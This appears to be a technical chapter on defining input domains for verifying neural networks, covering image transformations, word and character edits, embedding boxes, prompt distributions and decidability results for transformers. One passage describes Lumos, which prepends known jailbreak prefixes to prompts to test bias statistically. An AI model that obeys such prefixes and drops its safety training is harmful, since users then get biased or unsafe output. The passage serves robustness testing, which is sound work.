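The standard's rotated car has this form, with t as the angle and limits of −5 and 5 degrees. A uniform change in brightness is a simpler case. Take an image of 28 by 28 pixels, with all 784 intensities between 0.1 and 0.9, and add the same number b to each, where b is between −0.1 and 0.1:

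> D = { (x₁ + b, x₂ + b, …, x₇₈₄ + b) : −0.1 ≤ b ≤ 0.1 }.

If we treat each image as a point in a space with 784 dimensions, D is a line segment. The smallest box around it is the L∞ ball of radius 0.1, in which each pixel varies independently. The segment is a diagonal of this box and joins two of its roughly 10²³⁶ corners. The other corners are images in which some pixels become brighter and others darker.

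A classifier can be robust on the segment but not in the box. Suppose it reports an edge when the first pixel is brighter than the second by more than 0.05, and their intensities are 0.6 and 0.5. A uniform change in brightness leaves the difference at 0.1, so the answer never changes on the segment. In the box, the first pixel can fall to 0.5 while the second rises to 0.6, and the classifier no longer reports an edge. A proof of robustness for the box would also cover the segment, which lies inside it, but this counterexample lies outside the segment, so it is not evidence that the classifier is sensitive to brightness.

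For brightness, we can avoid the problem by adding a layer in front of the network. This layer takes b and produces the 784 intensities, so the combined network has one input, b, which ranges from −0.1 to 0.1.

Rotation is harder because the rotated pixels no longer line up with the original grid. A program typically computes each new intensity as a weighted average of nearby old ones. The weights depend on the angle, and as the angle changes, the image follows a curve through the input space instead of a straight line. A verifier needs a simpler set guaranteed to contain the whole curve.

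The crudest way is to use a box defined by the lowest and highest value of each pixel over all permitted angles. A tighter way is to bound each pixel by two straight lines that depend on the angle. Suppose an intensity rises from 0.4 at −5 degrees to 0.6 at 5 degrees and always stays within 0.01 of a straight line between them. The box allows any value from 0.4 to 0.6 at every angle, but the two lines limit the intensity at 0 degrees to between 0.49 and 0.51. The lines also preserve the connection between pixels, so if a neighbouring pixel gets darker as this one gets brighter, the verifier can exclude images in which both are at their brightest.

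We can only calculate the curve at finitely many angles, so we still have to show that it stays between the lines at the angles we didn't check. We can do this with a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast a quantity can change. Suppose we check every hundredth of a degree and the distance between curve and line never exceeds 0.009 at those angles. Every other angle is within 0.005 degrees of a checked one, so if the distance can't change by more than 0.2 per degree, it can grow by at most 0.001 between them and never exceeds 0.01.

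*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) combines piecewise linear bounds with Lipschitz optimisation. Research on such bounds goes back at least to a 2019 conference paper, *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, and continues in *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), which presents the Super-DeepG method.

Because a transformation has few parameters, one can also search them directly, which would be infeasible if every pixel could vary separately. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents GeoRobust, which looks for the worst combination of changes such as rotation and scaling by running the network, without analysing its layers. For one widely used image classifier, it found the worst case to high precision in a few seconds on average. Across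 18 classifiers, those with more parameters tended to be more robust, and adding layers helped more than making layers wider.

Several domains in the competition are meant to represent real changes. MetaRoom, for example, covers a camera that moves or turns inside a room. Its designers projected a detailed 3D scan of the room from different camera positions and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel, so the domain is again a box. The movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, which is 1/20,000 of the rotation in the standard's example. Boxes for larger movements would contain far more images that no camera could take, which may be one reason for the small limits.

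A second network can also generate the images. In a benchmark for aircraft that steer themselves along a taxiway, a generator produces the camera's view from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two values between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The benchmark joins the generator to the steering network, so the domain is defined by four ranges instead of thousands, and two of them have a clear physical meaning. But the proof covers only views that the generator can produce, which exclude snow if it never learned to generate it.

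### The face-capture example

The attributes in ISO/IEC's face-capture example look like ranges too, but they are harder to use than those of ACAS Xu:

| Attribute | Lower limit | Upper limit | What one needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the face | 40 by 40 pixels | None given | Where the face begins and ends |
| Visible share of the face | More than 70% | None given, but 100% by definition | How much of the face is hidden |
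| Vertical camera angle | 20 degrees below straight on | 30 degrees above | The positions of the camera and the head |
| Turn towards profile | None given | "Most" features still visible | Which features count, and how many are most |

The requirements state only lower limits for size and visibility. Visibility doesn't need a stated upper limit, since a face can't be more than 100% visible. For size, as for the speeds in property 3, the upper limit has to come from elsewhere. If the camera produces images of 640 by 480 pixels, a face that fits inside the frame is at most 480 pixels high, but a camera with a higher resolution would change the domain even if the requirements stayed the same. The camera angle has limits on both sides, if we count the points where performance starts to degrade as limits.

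Unlike speed in ACAS Xu, none of these values is an input to the network. Size comes closest, because one can count pixels after marking the outline of the face. A program that marks the outline must be a face detector. If that detector is the network under test, its mistakes would affect which images are in the domain, because any face it missed would be left out.

The pixels don't determine what share of a face is visible. Two people with the same eyes and forehead but different chins could look identical behind a large mask, with 72% of one face showing and 68% of the other. The same image would then be both inside and outside the domain. The camera angle is also ambiguous. A person who tilts their head down 25 degrees in front of a camera level with their face gives the network roughly the same view as a person who looks straight ahead while the camera is 25 degrees above. If the angle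 is measured by the camera's height, only the first picture is straight on.

A developer could make a domain out of these attributes by using a 3D model of a head and treating the image as a transformation of it, with a range for the size, the angle and the position of a mask. The program draws each image from exact values for all of these, so every image is clearly inside or outside the domain. The resulting proof would apply to that head, with the lighting and background the developer chose.

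## Domains of text: sentence length, vocabulary and permitted edits

Ranges, norm balls and transformations all require every input to be a list with the same number of values. Texts vary in length, but setting a maximum length fixes the number of positions. If a text may have at most 20 words, each of 20 positions holds either a word or nothing. The domain is then finite if the vocabulary is finite.

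Limiting texts to 20 words gives a finite domain only if the list of permitted words is also finite. If any string of letters and hyphens counts as a word, there are infinitely many one-word texts, because Kornai's "great-great-grandfather" remains a single word no matter how many times we add "great-".

A maximum sentence length also needs a unit, which ISO/IEC doesn't state when it gives this attribute as an example. The usual unit for language models is the token, a piece of text that can be as short as a character or as long as a word. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed list before the network receives it.

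| What the limit counts | Does the limit make the domain finite? |
|---|---|
| Characters | Yes, if the alphabet is finite |
| Tokens | Yes, because the list of tokens is finite |
| Words | Only if the list of permitted words is finite |
| Sentences | Only if the length of each sentence also has a limit |

A limit in words doesn't translate exactly into a limit in tokens. A tokenizer may have a single token for "robot" but none for the misspelling "robt", so it splits the misspelling into several. A typo can therefore push a text over a token limit without changing the number of words.

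### Padding, truncation and the context window

A network with a fixed number of positions needs a rule for texts that are too short or too long. For short texts, a program usually fills the empty positions with a special padding symbol, which can create inputs that no text produces. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "a" and "b" and there are two positions. Six nonempty texts fit (a, b, aa, ab, ba and bb), but with padding as a third symbol there are nine ways to fill the positions. One of the extra three is the empty text. The other two have padding before a letter, which never happens if the program pads only at the end. A verifier that allows any symbol in any position would examine all nine and might report a counterexample that no text produces.

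Long texts are usually truncated to fit the network's input. Suppose a classifier of film reviews receives only the first 200 tokens. Infinitely many reviews can share those tokens and so get the same label, which means that a proof about one network input covers all of them. This guarantee is not very useful, because a review that praises the actors for 200 tokens and then advises against seeing the film gets the same label as one that goes on praising them.

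A language model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. In a chatbot, the window usually has to hold the developer's instructions, the earlier conversation and the reply as well as the user's latest message. The room for that message shrinks as the conversation goes on, so the size of the window alone doesn't determine how long a message can be.

Window sizes also differ between models and can change with a new version, so the domain of a specification that covers "any text that fits" could change without anybody editing the specification. It is safer to state a limit and what happens to longer texts. A system might reject them, drop the end or drop the oldest messages, and each rule gives the network different inputs for the same text.

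### What a length limit leaves out

A length limit alone leaves far too many texts to check, and nearly all of them are gibberish. As with the set of all valid images, no single label is correct for every text, since texts of up to 20 words include rave reviews, complaints and shopping lists.

A range of token numbers can't restrict a text domain in a meaningful way, because a tokenizer can give neighbouring numbers to unrelated tokens. A range from 4,000 to 4,100, for example, would pick out an arbitrary collection. People who verify text classifiers therefore usually start from one example and specify the permitted changes, as others do with images.

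### Replacing words

Suppose a sentence has 20 words and each word has 8 permitted substitutes. Each position then has 9 options, including the original word, so there are 9²⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, variants. If at most two words may change, the number falls to

> 1 + 20 × 8 + 190 × 8² = 12,321.

The terms count the original, the variants with one new word and the variants with two. There are 190 ways to choose two positions out of 20. A computer can run a network on all 12,321 variants, but not on 1.2 × 10¹⁹.

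*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) presented the first networks trained to have robustness proofs for the larger kind of domain, in which every word may change at once. The substitutes come from a 2018 attack by Alzantot and colleagues. Each word's candidates are its eight nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) adjusted to keep opposites such as "good" and "bad" far apart. A candidate must also lie within a maximum distance of the word and must not make the text much less probable according to a language model.

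In the original attack, the permitted substitutes depended on the changes already made, so replacing one word could allow or forbid the replacement of another. Jia and colleagues objected that this makes the set of possible attacks hard to define. In their specification, each position in the original text has its own set of substitutes, and a variant belongs to the domain if every word comes from the set for its position. Under this definition, IMDB film reviews have a median of 10³¹ variants, and one has 10²⁷¹.

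The definition does not guarantee that the variants keep their meaning. Jia and colleagues give examples such as "films" becoming "movies", which is harmless, and "best" becoming "better", which is harmless in most reviews. But in a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, changing "good" to "best" can change the right answer, and a specification that still requires the old answer would then require a wrong one.

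### One box for all the variants

Jia and colleagues turn each set of substitutes into ranges to cover all the variants at once. A text classifier first replaces each word with its vector. For each position in the text, a program finds the lowest and highest value of each number in the vectors of the permitted words. The 20-word example takes 20 × 9 = 180 vectors, and the ranges form a box that contains all 1.2 × 10¹⁹ variants.

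Interval bound propagation then carries the ranges through the network, using each layer's ranges to calculate the lowest and highest value that every number in the next layer could take. For a weighted sum, the lowest value uses the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights. If the correct label has the highest score even in the worst case at the last layer, it has the highest score for every variant.

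The box also contains points that belong to no word. Suppose two numbers represent each word and three words are permitted: "good" at (0.8, 0.3), "great" at (0.9, 0.6) and "fine" at (0.5, 0.4). The network labels a word positive if the first number is larger than the second. It labels all three words positive, with differences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. But the smallest box around them runs from 0.5 to 0.9 and from 0.3 to 0.6, so it includes the point (0.5, 0.6), where the difference is −0.1. The method therefore can't prove that the label is always positive, although it is positive for all three words.

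Jia and colleagues reduced this problem through training. They added a layer that rearranges the word vectors so that boxes fit them more closely, and they trained the network to keep both its ordinary and worst-case error low. They began training with boxes shrunk around the original words and gradually enlarged them to full size.

The tests used the IMDB reviews and SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the network decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In SNLI, only the second sentence could change. Against an attack that searched for harmful substitutions, normally trained networks had an accuracy of 8% on IMDB and 41% on SNLI. Adding altered texts to the training data raised this to 35% and 71%, and training on the bounds raised it to 75% on both. An attack can miss harmful combinations, so these percentages overstate how many texts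 are safe. The bounds don't miss any allowed combinations, and they proved robustness for a large fraction of the test examples.

Interval bounds work less well for deep networks because the ranges widen at every layer. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), interval bounds gave no usable result for BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of cases on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp reviews.

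Many methods for larger models use randomised smoothing. A program makes thousands of randomly altered copies of a text, runs the network on each and returns the most frequent label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, no permitted edit can change the winner. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the network alone, and has a small chance of being wrong because the copies are a sample. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, list text studies in which the accepted chance of error ranges from 0.1% to 5%.

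A box also can't represent a limit on how many words change. Even if at most two words may change, they can be any two, so every position needs a range that includes all its substitutes. So the box for the 12,321 variants is the same as the box for 1.2 × 10¹⁹. If interval bounds fail on that box, checking the 12,321 variants individually may still show whether the network is robust on them.

### Inserting and deleting

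Some edits, such as deleting words, change the length of the text. If an editor may delete any of the 20 words, up to 2²⁰ (about a million) texts can result. We can't expect the label to stay the same for all of them, since a deletion may remove a review's only "not". Casadio and colleagues describe a more suitable condition, that the network should not become more confident as words are deleted. Welbl and colleagues verified this condition in 2020.

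For typing errors, the usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. "Robt" is at distance 1 from "robot". "Rboot" is at distance 2, because swapping two neighbouring letters takes two edits. A domain limited to one edit therefore excludes such swaps, which are one of the most common typing errors.

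A limit on the number of edits also limits the length of the text, so the domain needs no separate length limit. After at most k edits, a text of m characters has between m − k and m + k characters, so with a finite alphabet the domain is finite. For example, "are you a robot?" has 16 characters. With an alphabet of 26 letters and four other symbols, including the space, one replacement gives 464 new texts, one deletion gives 16 and one insertion gives 494. If at most one edit is allowed, the domain has 975 members, including the original.

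Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, 2025) found up to 33,742 one-edit variants per text in SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, and up to 85,686 in AG-News, a set of news items. Earlier work allowed only replacing characters with those on nearby keys of an English keyboard, which gave at most 206 variants per text in SST-2 and 722 in AG-News.

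Interval bounds can't handle insertions directly, because each range belongs to a position, and one extra letter at the start of a text shifts all the letters after it. Even without insertions, if a domain allows any character to replace any other, every position has the full range, so the box these ranges form contains every text of the same length.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid boxes by calculating the most that a single edit can change the output. Their method, LipsLev, finds a limit for each layer of the network and multiplies these limits. Suppose one edit can change the word vectors by at most 2, the next layer can triple this change and the last layer halves it. One edit can then change the difference between the two leading scores by at most 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3. If the right label leads by 7 points, two edits can reduce its lead by at most 6, so the label is safe against any two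 edits, but a third might change it. To get useful results, they trained networks in which every layer had a limit of 1.

The table shows their results for each dataset, using the version of the network with the most proofs at two edits:

| Dataset | Correct on the original text | Correct on every one-edit variant, checked individually | Proved for one edit | Proved for two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
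| AG-News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| Fake-News (50 texts) | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 75.33% |
| IMDB | 69.57% | 61.00% | 28.73% | 6.80% |

On AG-News, LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds per text, whereas checking every one-edit variant took 29 seconds. An interval method adapted to insertions took even longer and proved robustness for only 29.10% of texts. The difference between the third and fourth columns is the share of texts for which the network is robust to one edit but LipsLev can't prove it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues could not check every two-edit variant, so the true share of texts for which the network is robust to two edits is unknown.

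Obtaining the proofs lowers accuracy. In a separate test on SST-2, ordinarily trained networks were 86% to 89% accurate but had no proofs, while networks with the limits were 63% to 67% accurate. Another network, trained with a heavy penalty on sensitivity, had 56.2% accuracy and proofs for 55.7% of the texts. That accuracy is barely above the 55.7% of a classifier that gives every text the same answer, which is perfectly robust on any domain but useless.

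Longer texts were easier to verify, even though they have more variants. On AG-News, verified texts averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for the rest. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that a single character matters less to the meaning of a longer text. Requiring robustness to one edit is therefore more demanding for a headline than for an article, and a specification that covers both might set the limit as a share of text length.

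LipsLev works for small convolutional networks, which process a text through a sliding window of a few characters. It doesn't extend easily to transformers, the design behind current language models, because a single typo can make the tokenizer replace one token with several, and because there is no fixed limit on how strongly a standard transformer reacts to changes in its input. *CERT-ED* (2024) instead uses a statistical method to give an edit-distance guarantee for a smoothed classifier. Under its formula, replacements are the worst case, so a guarantee against r replacements also covers any mixture of r insertions, deletions and replacements.

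### Regions of embedding space

All these methods start from a set of permitted texts. A verifier can instead examine a region, such as an L∞ ball, around a sentence's embedding. The embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces for the whole sentence, ideally so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists.

The embedding gap is wider for text than for the aircraft in the previous section. Every permitted combination of speeds and distances corresponds to a possible encounter, but most points in an embedding space correspond to no sentence, and a point can't be converted back into words. A region of the space may contain only the sentence at its centre, or it may contain sentences with a different meaning. Membership is definite, and a program can easily test it, but a person can't tell by reading a sentence whether it falls inside the region.

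Casadio and colleagues studied the problem with two tasks in which a chatbot must recognise certain questions. One dataset, R-U-A-Robot, contains 6,800 variations on "Are you a robot?" and similar-looking questions. Half are positive examples, including 680 ambiguous ones that the researchers added to be safe. This task responds to legislation that forbids chatbots from misleading people about being artificial. The other dataset contains 1,417 medical questions and 1,500 non-medical ones, and the aim is to stop a chatbot from giving medical advice.

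Their *semantic subspaces* are boxes around sentences that should mean the same thing:

1. Take a sentence, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?"
2. Generate variants of it. Simple rules introduce typing errors, delete or repeat words and change the word order or the tense. A language model can also rephrase the whole sentence.
3. Convert the sentence and its variants into lists of 30 numbers.
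4. Rotate the coordinates so that they follow the directions in which the points spread out most, and draw the smallest box around the points.

Without the rotation, a box around points on a diagonal would be mostly empty. The convex hull would leave less empty space, but the time to compute it in 30 dimensions grows with the fifteenth power of the number of points.

Casadio and colleagues compare regions by two measures. *Verifiability* is the share of regions for which a verifier proves that the classifier labels every point correctly. *Generalisability* is the share of newly generated variants that fall inside the regions. The table gives both measures for an ordinary classifier, with ERAN as the verifier. A cube is an L∞ ball around one sentence. The semantic boxes use word edits for the robot questions and rephrasings by the program Polyjuice for the medical ones.

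| Dataset | Regions | Verifiability | Generalisability |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot | One large box | 0.00% | 50.91% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| R-U-A-Robot | Semantic boxes | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical | One large box | 0.00% | 37.13% |
| Medical | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Medical | Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 97.86% | 0.09% |
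| Medical | Semantic boxes | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest cubes have the highest verifiability, but reporting only that measure hides the fact that the proofs cover almost no text beyond the original sentences. Of 11,209 new variants of the medical questions, only 10 fell inside any of the 989 cubes.

Semantic boxes do much better on the medical questions, where they contain about as many variants as the larger cubes and the verifier proves ten times as many boxes as cubes. The benefit is less clear on the robot questions. The boxes contain 47.67% of the variants, but that figure includes unproved boxes. ERAN proved only 1.80% of the boxes, and Marabou, a more precise verifier, proved 11.69%. The new variants also came from the same kinds of rules as the boxes, so generalisability may overstate how many questions from real users would fall inside the boxes.

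Casadio and colleagues also improved the results by searching each semantic box for the points the classifier handled worst and training it on those. The highest share that Marabou could prove for any kind of semantic box rose from 11.69% to 45.87% for the robot questions and from 66.83% to 83.48% for the medical ones. Adding the variants to the training data lowered the share for every kind of medical box and had mixed results on the robot questions.

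The verifier also made a large difference. For the same classifier and the same medical boxes, the share verified ranged from 29.10% with CORA to 88.41% with α,β-CROWN. A proof therefore exists for most of the boxes that CORA failed to verify.

### Sentences with the wrong meaning

A verified box can contain a sentence that doesn't belong there. Casadio and colleagues asked the language model Vicuna to rephrase a question that ended by asking whether the chatbot was human. One result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If this sentence lies in a verified box, the classifier is guaranteed to give it the wrong label.

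They call the share of boxes that contain at least one sentence of the wrong class the *embedding error*. To measure it, they built new boxes from typing errors, word edits and Vicuna's rephrasings. They also discarded variants whose embeddings differed too much from the original's. With the best classifiers, the results were:

| | R-U-A-Robot | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes with a proof | 21.89% | 73.47% |
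| New variants inside boxes with a proof | 21.65% | 70.6% |
| Embedding error | 3 of 3,400 boxes | 0 of 989 boxes |

The embedding error of 0.09% counts only variants of sentences that already had a negative label. It leaves out rephrasings of positive sentences that have lost their meaning, because these are inside the box by construction. Such rephrasings are fairly common. Two people judged 50 of Vicuna's rephrasings for R-U-A-Robot, and one found the label wrong in 20% of cases and the other in 24%. They often disagreed about which ones, partly because it is unclear which questions require a chatbot to identify itself. The filter, which discarded about a third of the rephrasings for the positive robot questions, may have removed some of these, but it compares embeddings and can't check meaning directly.

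On the robot questions, the final classifier recognised 98.94% of the positive test sentences, up from 91.29% without the special training, but the share of its positive answers that were correct fell from 95.68% to 85.07%. Casadio and colleagues accept this fall because an unnecessary "I am a chatbot" does little harm.

The proofs cover only a small classifier with about 10,000 parameters, not the embedding model that feeds it, which has at least 22 million. The strongest verifiers can handle tens of millions of parameters, while large language models have billions. Casadio and colleagues therefore propose using the classifier as a filter that examines each question before it reaches the language model and sends the critical ones to a system with fixed answers.

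### Distributions of prompts

To say something about a large language model as a whole, one can give up the claim about every input and estimate how often a condition holds. The specification then has this form:

> If x is drawn at random from the distribution Q, the probability that f(x) meets condition P is at least p.

The distribution Q takes the place of the domain D. It determines which prompts can occur and how likely each one is.

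*Lumos* (2025) describes such a specification for social bias. It starts with a set of prompts that are identical except for a sensitive attribute of the person they mention, such as gender or race. A program then builds a prefix by taking a known jailbreak (a text written to make a model ignore its safety training) and mixing in other provocative instructions at random. It puts the same prefix in front of every prompt. P requires the model's answers to have the same meaning, so it applies to several outputs together.

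The guarantee is statistical. If the true rate of violations were 1% or more, the chance of drawing 300 sets of prompts independently and finding no violation would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Finding none therefore gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The calculation doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of possible prompts. It doesn't need a length limit either, because a program can draw from an infinite set by adding another instruction with probability ½ each time and otherwise stopping.

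A guarantee over a distribution of prompts allows some prompts to fail even when the guarantee is correct. Randomised smoothing instead gives a guarantee that covers every text within the permitted edits, with a small chance that the guarantee as a whole is false.

Listing the possible prompts is therefore not enough to describe Q. Suppose a model never fails with short prefixes but fails with 20% of long ones. If 10% of the prefixes are long, the failure rate is 2%. If half of them are long, it is 10%, even though the possible prompts are the same. We can also infer little from either rate about how often the model fails when people choose their prompts deliberately, because an attacker who finds a prompt that reliably causes a failure can send it every time.

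## What can be proved when inputs have no size limit

Text domains usually limit the size of each input, either directly or through the number of permitted edits. But some requirements apply to inputs of any size. For example, a spam filter may need to reject every message that contains a certain link, however long the message is. Whether it is possible to prove that a network meets such a requirement depends on the kind of network, how it stores numbers and which attribute has no limit.

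A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if some algorithm stops with the right answer in every case. It is *undecidable* if no such algorithm exists, however much time and memory a computer has. Here the question is whether a network satisfies a specification, and the cases are all networks and specifications of a certain kind. An algorithm that decides this question would be a sound and complete verifier, where sound means it never proves a specification that the network violates, and complete means it proves every specification that the network satisfies.

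Decidable questions can still take a very long time to answer. A question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. "Is there a counterexample?" is often in NP, because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. For questions in the class NEXPTIME, the evidence may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. A question is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class, a meaning unrelated to "complete" in "complete verifiers". Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete question, and theorists have proved that none exists for NEXPTIME-complete questions.

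### Infinite ranges

Inputs whose values have an infinite range are much easier to handle than inputs of unlimited size. Each unit in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs 0 if z is negative and z otherwise. Once we fix which of these two cases applies to each unit, the network is a linear function, and linear inequalities describe the inputs that produce those cases. If the domain and the output condition are also linear, searching these inputs for a counterexample is a linear program, which standard methods can solve even if the values have infinite ranges.

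Albarghouthi's toy network, f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1), has one unit and so two linear pieces. To check whether the output is at most 3 for every real x, we look for a counterexample in each piece. When x is below −0.5, the output is 0, so there is none. In the other piece, the output is 2x + 1, which equals 4 at x = 1.5, so the claim is false. The claim that the output is never negative has no counterexample in either piece, which proves it for every real x.

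A network with N units has at most 2^N pieces. For 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a verifier must rule out most of them in large groups. But the number is finite whatever the input ranges are, so the question is decidable.

Some common ways of encoding a ReLU network do require finite limits. One of them adds a variable a for each unit, which is 1 if the unit outputs z and 0 if it outputs 0. If z lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, the output y has to satisfy

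> y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

When a = 1, the last inequality becomes y ≤ z, so y equals z. When a = 0, the third forces y to be 0. Engineers call these *big-M* constraints because they often use one large number M in place of both u and −l. M can't be infinite, and a value that is too small removes part of the domain without warning. With M = 100, a verifier for the toy network would ignore every x above 49.5 and could wrongly conclude that the output never exceeds 100.

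Faster verifiers replace each unit with a region between straight lines. The lower lines are y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, and the upper line is

> y ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

If only u is infinite, we can use y ≤ z − l, and if only l is infinite, we can use y ≤ u. If both are infinite, there is no upper line, because it would need a slope of at least 1 to stay above max(0, z) for large positive z and a slope of at most 0 for large negative z. A verifier that relies on these lines then has no upper limit for y and may be inconclusive even when the specification is true. It can still make progress by splitting the unit into its two modes.

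### Texts of any length

When a text can have any length, the number of possible inputs to the network has no limit, so there is no finite list of linear programs to solve. A simple program can still search for a counterexample by running the network on all texts in order of length. If a counterexample exists, the program will eventually find it and stop. Otherwise it will run forever, and its user will never know whether a longer search would find one.

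Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, proved that for some transformers no algorithm can do better than this in every case. They studied encoders, which process a whole text and produce a number. An encoder accepts a text if this number is 1, and they asked whether a given encoder accepts at least one text.

Robustness questions can be framed as whether an encoder accepts any input. For example, suppose an encoder should accept a text only if every key from a certain list is immediately followed by a suitable value. A counterexample is a text that the encoder accepts even though a key lacks its value. More generally, if we can build a second encoder that accepts exactly the counterexamples to a specification, the specification is true when the second encoder accepts nothing.

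Conversely, if it is undecidable whether an encoder accepts any text, then verification is undecidable too. "This encoder accepts no text" is itself a specification, whose domain is the set of all texts. A verifier that could handle every specification could therefore decide whether the encoder accepts any text.

What can be proved depends on how the encoder stores numbers and on whether the text has a maximum length. Position codes are numbers that represent each symbol's position in the text. A problem is NEXPTIME-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME.

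| Numbers in the encoder | Maximum length | Does the encoder accept some text? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | Undecidable |
| More bits for longer texts, in proportion to the logarithm of the length | None | Undecidable |
| Any that a program can compute with | n, written in unary | Decidable, and NP-complete if the encoders can be as expressive as in the first row |
| Any that a program can compute with | n, written in binary | Decidable, and NEXPTIME-complete under the same condition |
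| Fixed number of bits, position codes that repeat | None | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed number of bits, any position codes | None | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

The proof for exact numbers uses a tiling puzzle. The puzzle consists of a finite set of tiles, rules about which tiles may be neighbours, a starting tile and a final tile. The task is to build a triangle that obeys the rules, with one tile in row 0, two in row 1 and so on. A text can describe a triangle by listing its tiles row by row. Sälzer and colleagues construct a four-layer encoder that accepts a text only if it describes a valid triangle:

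1. The first two layers calculate the row and column of each tile.
2. The third layer compares each tile with the next one in its row and with the one in the same column of the next row. For a tile in row i, the latter is i + 1 places further along in the text.
3. The fourth layer combines the results of these checks.

A verifier that worked for all such encoders could be used to determine whether any given puzzle has a solution. No algorithm can do this for every puzzle, because there is no limit on how many rows a solution may need.

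If texts have a maximum length, the domain is finite, so a program can in principle run the encoder on every text. The question is therefore decidable for any computable encoder.

The table has two entries for a maximum length because theorists measure time relative to the length of the question, which includes the number n. A limit of 1,000 takes 1,000 marks to write in unary but only 10 digits in binary. A counterexample may have 1,000 symbols, which is about as long as the unary question but much longer than the binary one. The computer does the same work in both cases. Still, the binary result is a useful warning, because an engineer who adds three zeros to a length limit barely changes the specification while allowing texts a thousand times longer.

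The tiling proof assumes exact numbers, but it also holds when precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. The largest numbers it needs, such as sums of positions, grow only as a power of the length, so a logarithmic number of bits can hold them. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes the view that exact numbers are unrealistic as widespread, and gives logarithmic precision as a common choice.

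The proof also uses "hard" attention, in which each position takes information only from the highest-scoring positions, whereas transformers in practice use softmax, which spreads attention over all positions. Sälzer and colleagues left the softmax case open. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin report in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) that a 2026 paper has since proved verification undecidable for softmax transformers too, if their precision is finite but has no upper limit.

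### Fixed precision

Deployed models use a fixed number of bits for each number, and a language model's context window limits the length of its input. With either limit alone, the undecidability results no longer apply, at least for the encoders in the table. A finite window helps only in principle, since it still allows far too many texts to check individually.

Fixed precision itself implies a length limit, so nobody has to choose one. An encoder with a fixed number of bits can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so if it accepts an extremely long text, we can cut out some stretch without changing the output. The length of the stretch must be a multiple of the period with which the position codes repeat, so that the remaining symbols keep their codes. By repeating such cuts, Sälzer and colleagues show that an encoder that accepts at least one text also accepts one of at most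 2^p symbols, where p is a polynomial in the size of the encoder. A verifier therefore needs to check only texts up to that length, but if p is 100, the limit is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ symbols.

Other transformers with fixed precision can require even longer texts. Bergsträßer and colleagues study a model in which each position takes information from exactly one other position. It can also ignore later positions and choose the nearest match among the earlier ones, which lets a small network check a long count. Consider texts of the form

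> 0000a#0001b#0010c# … 1111b#

in which a four-digit binary counter goes up by one at each step, and each counter is followed by a letter. At every "#", the network compares the current counter with the one before the previous "#". The network needs to handle only four digits at a time, but the shortest text it accepts has 16 × 6 = 96 symbols. A 20-digit counter would require about 23 million.

Bergsträßer and colleagues arrange such counters in rows and columns to construct transformers whose size is polynomial in n but whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 5, that is about 4.3 billion symbols, so if acceptance stands for an error, testing every text of up to a billion symbols would not find it. This doesn't contradict the limit of 2^p, because the encoders it applies to cannot ignore later positions and pick the nearest earlier match.

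Deciding whether one of these transformers accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. Under standard assumptions, any algorithm for this problem takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same texts is equally hard.

The researchers built these worst cases by hand, and it is unclear whether training ever produces anything similar. Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether transformers can learn such compact solutions. They suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode large counters. One candidate from their own results is the class in which every layer ignores later positions and chooses the earliest match instead of the nearest. For this class, the complexity of the question drops to NEXPTIME.

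Another way to reason about inputs of all lengths at once is to translate the network into a logical formula. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows how to translate a softmax transformer with fixed precision and no position codes into an equivalent formula about the order of symbols in a text. An algorithm can decide whether at least one text satisfies such a formula, but this only helps in practice if the formula is small enough to handle.

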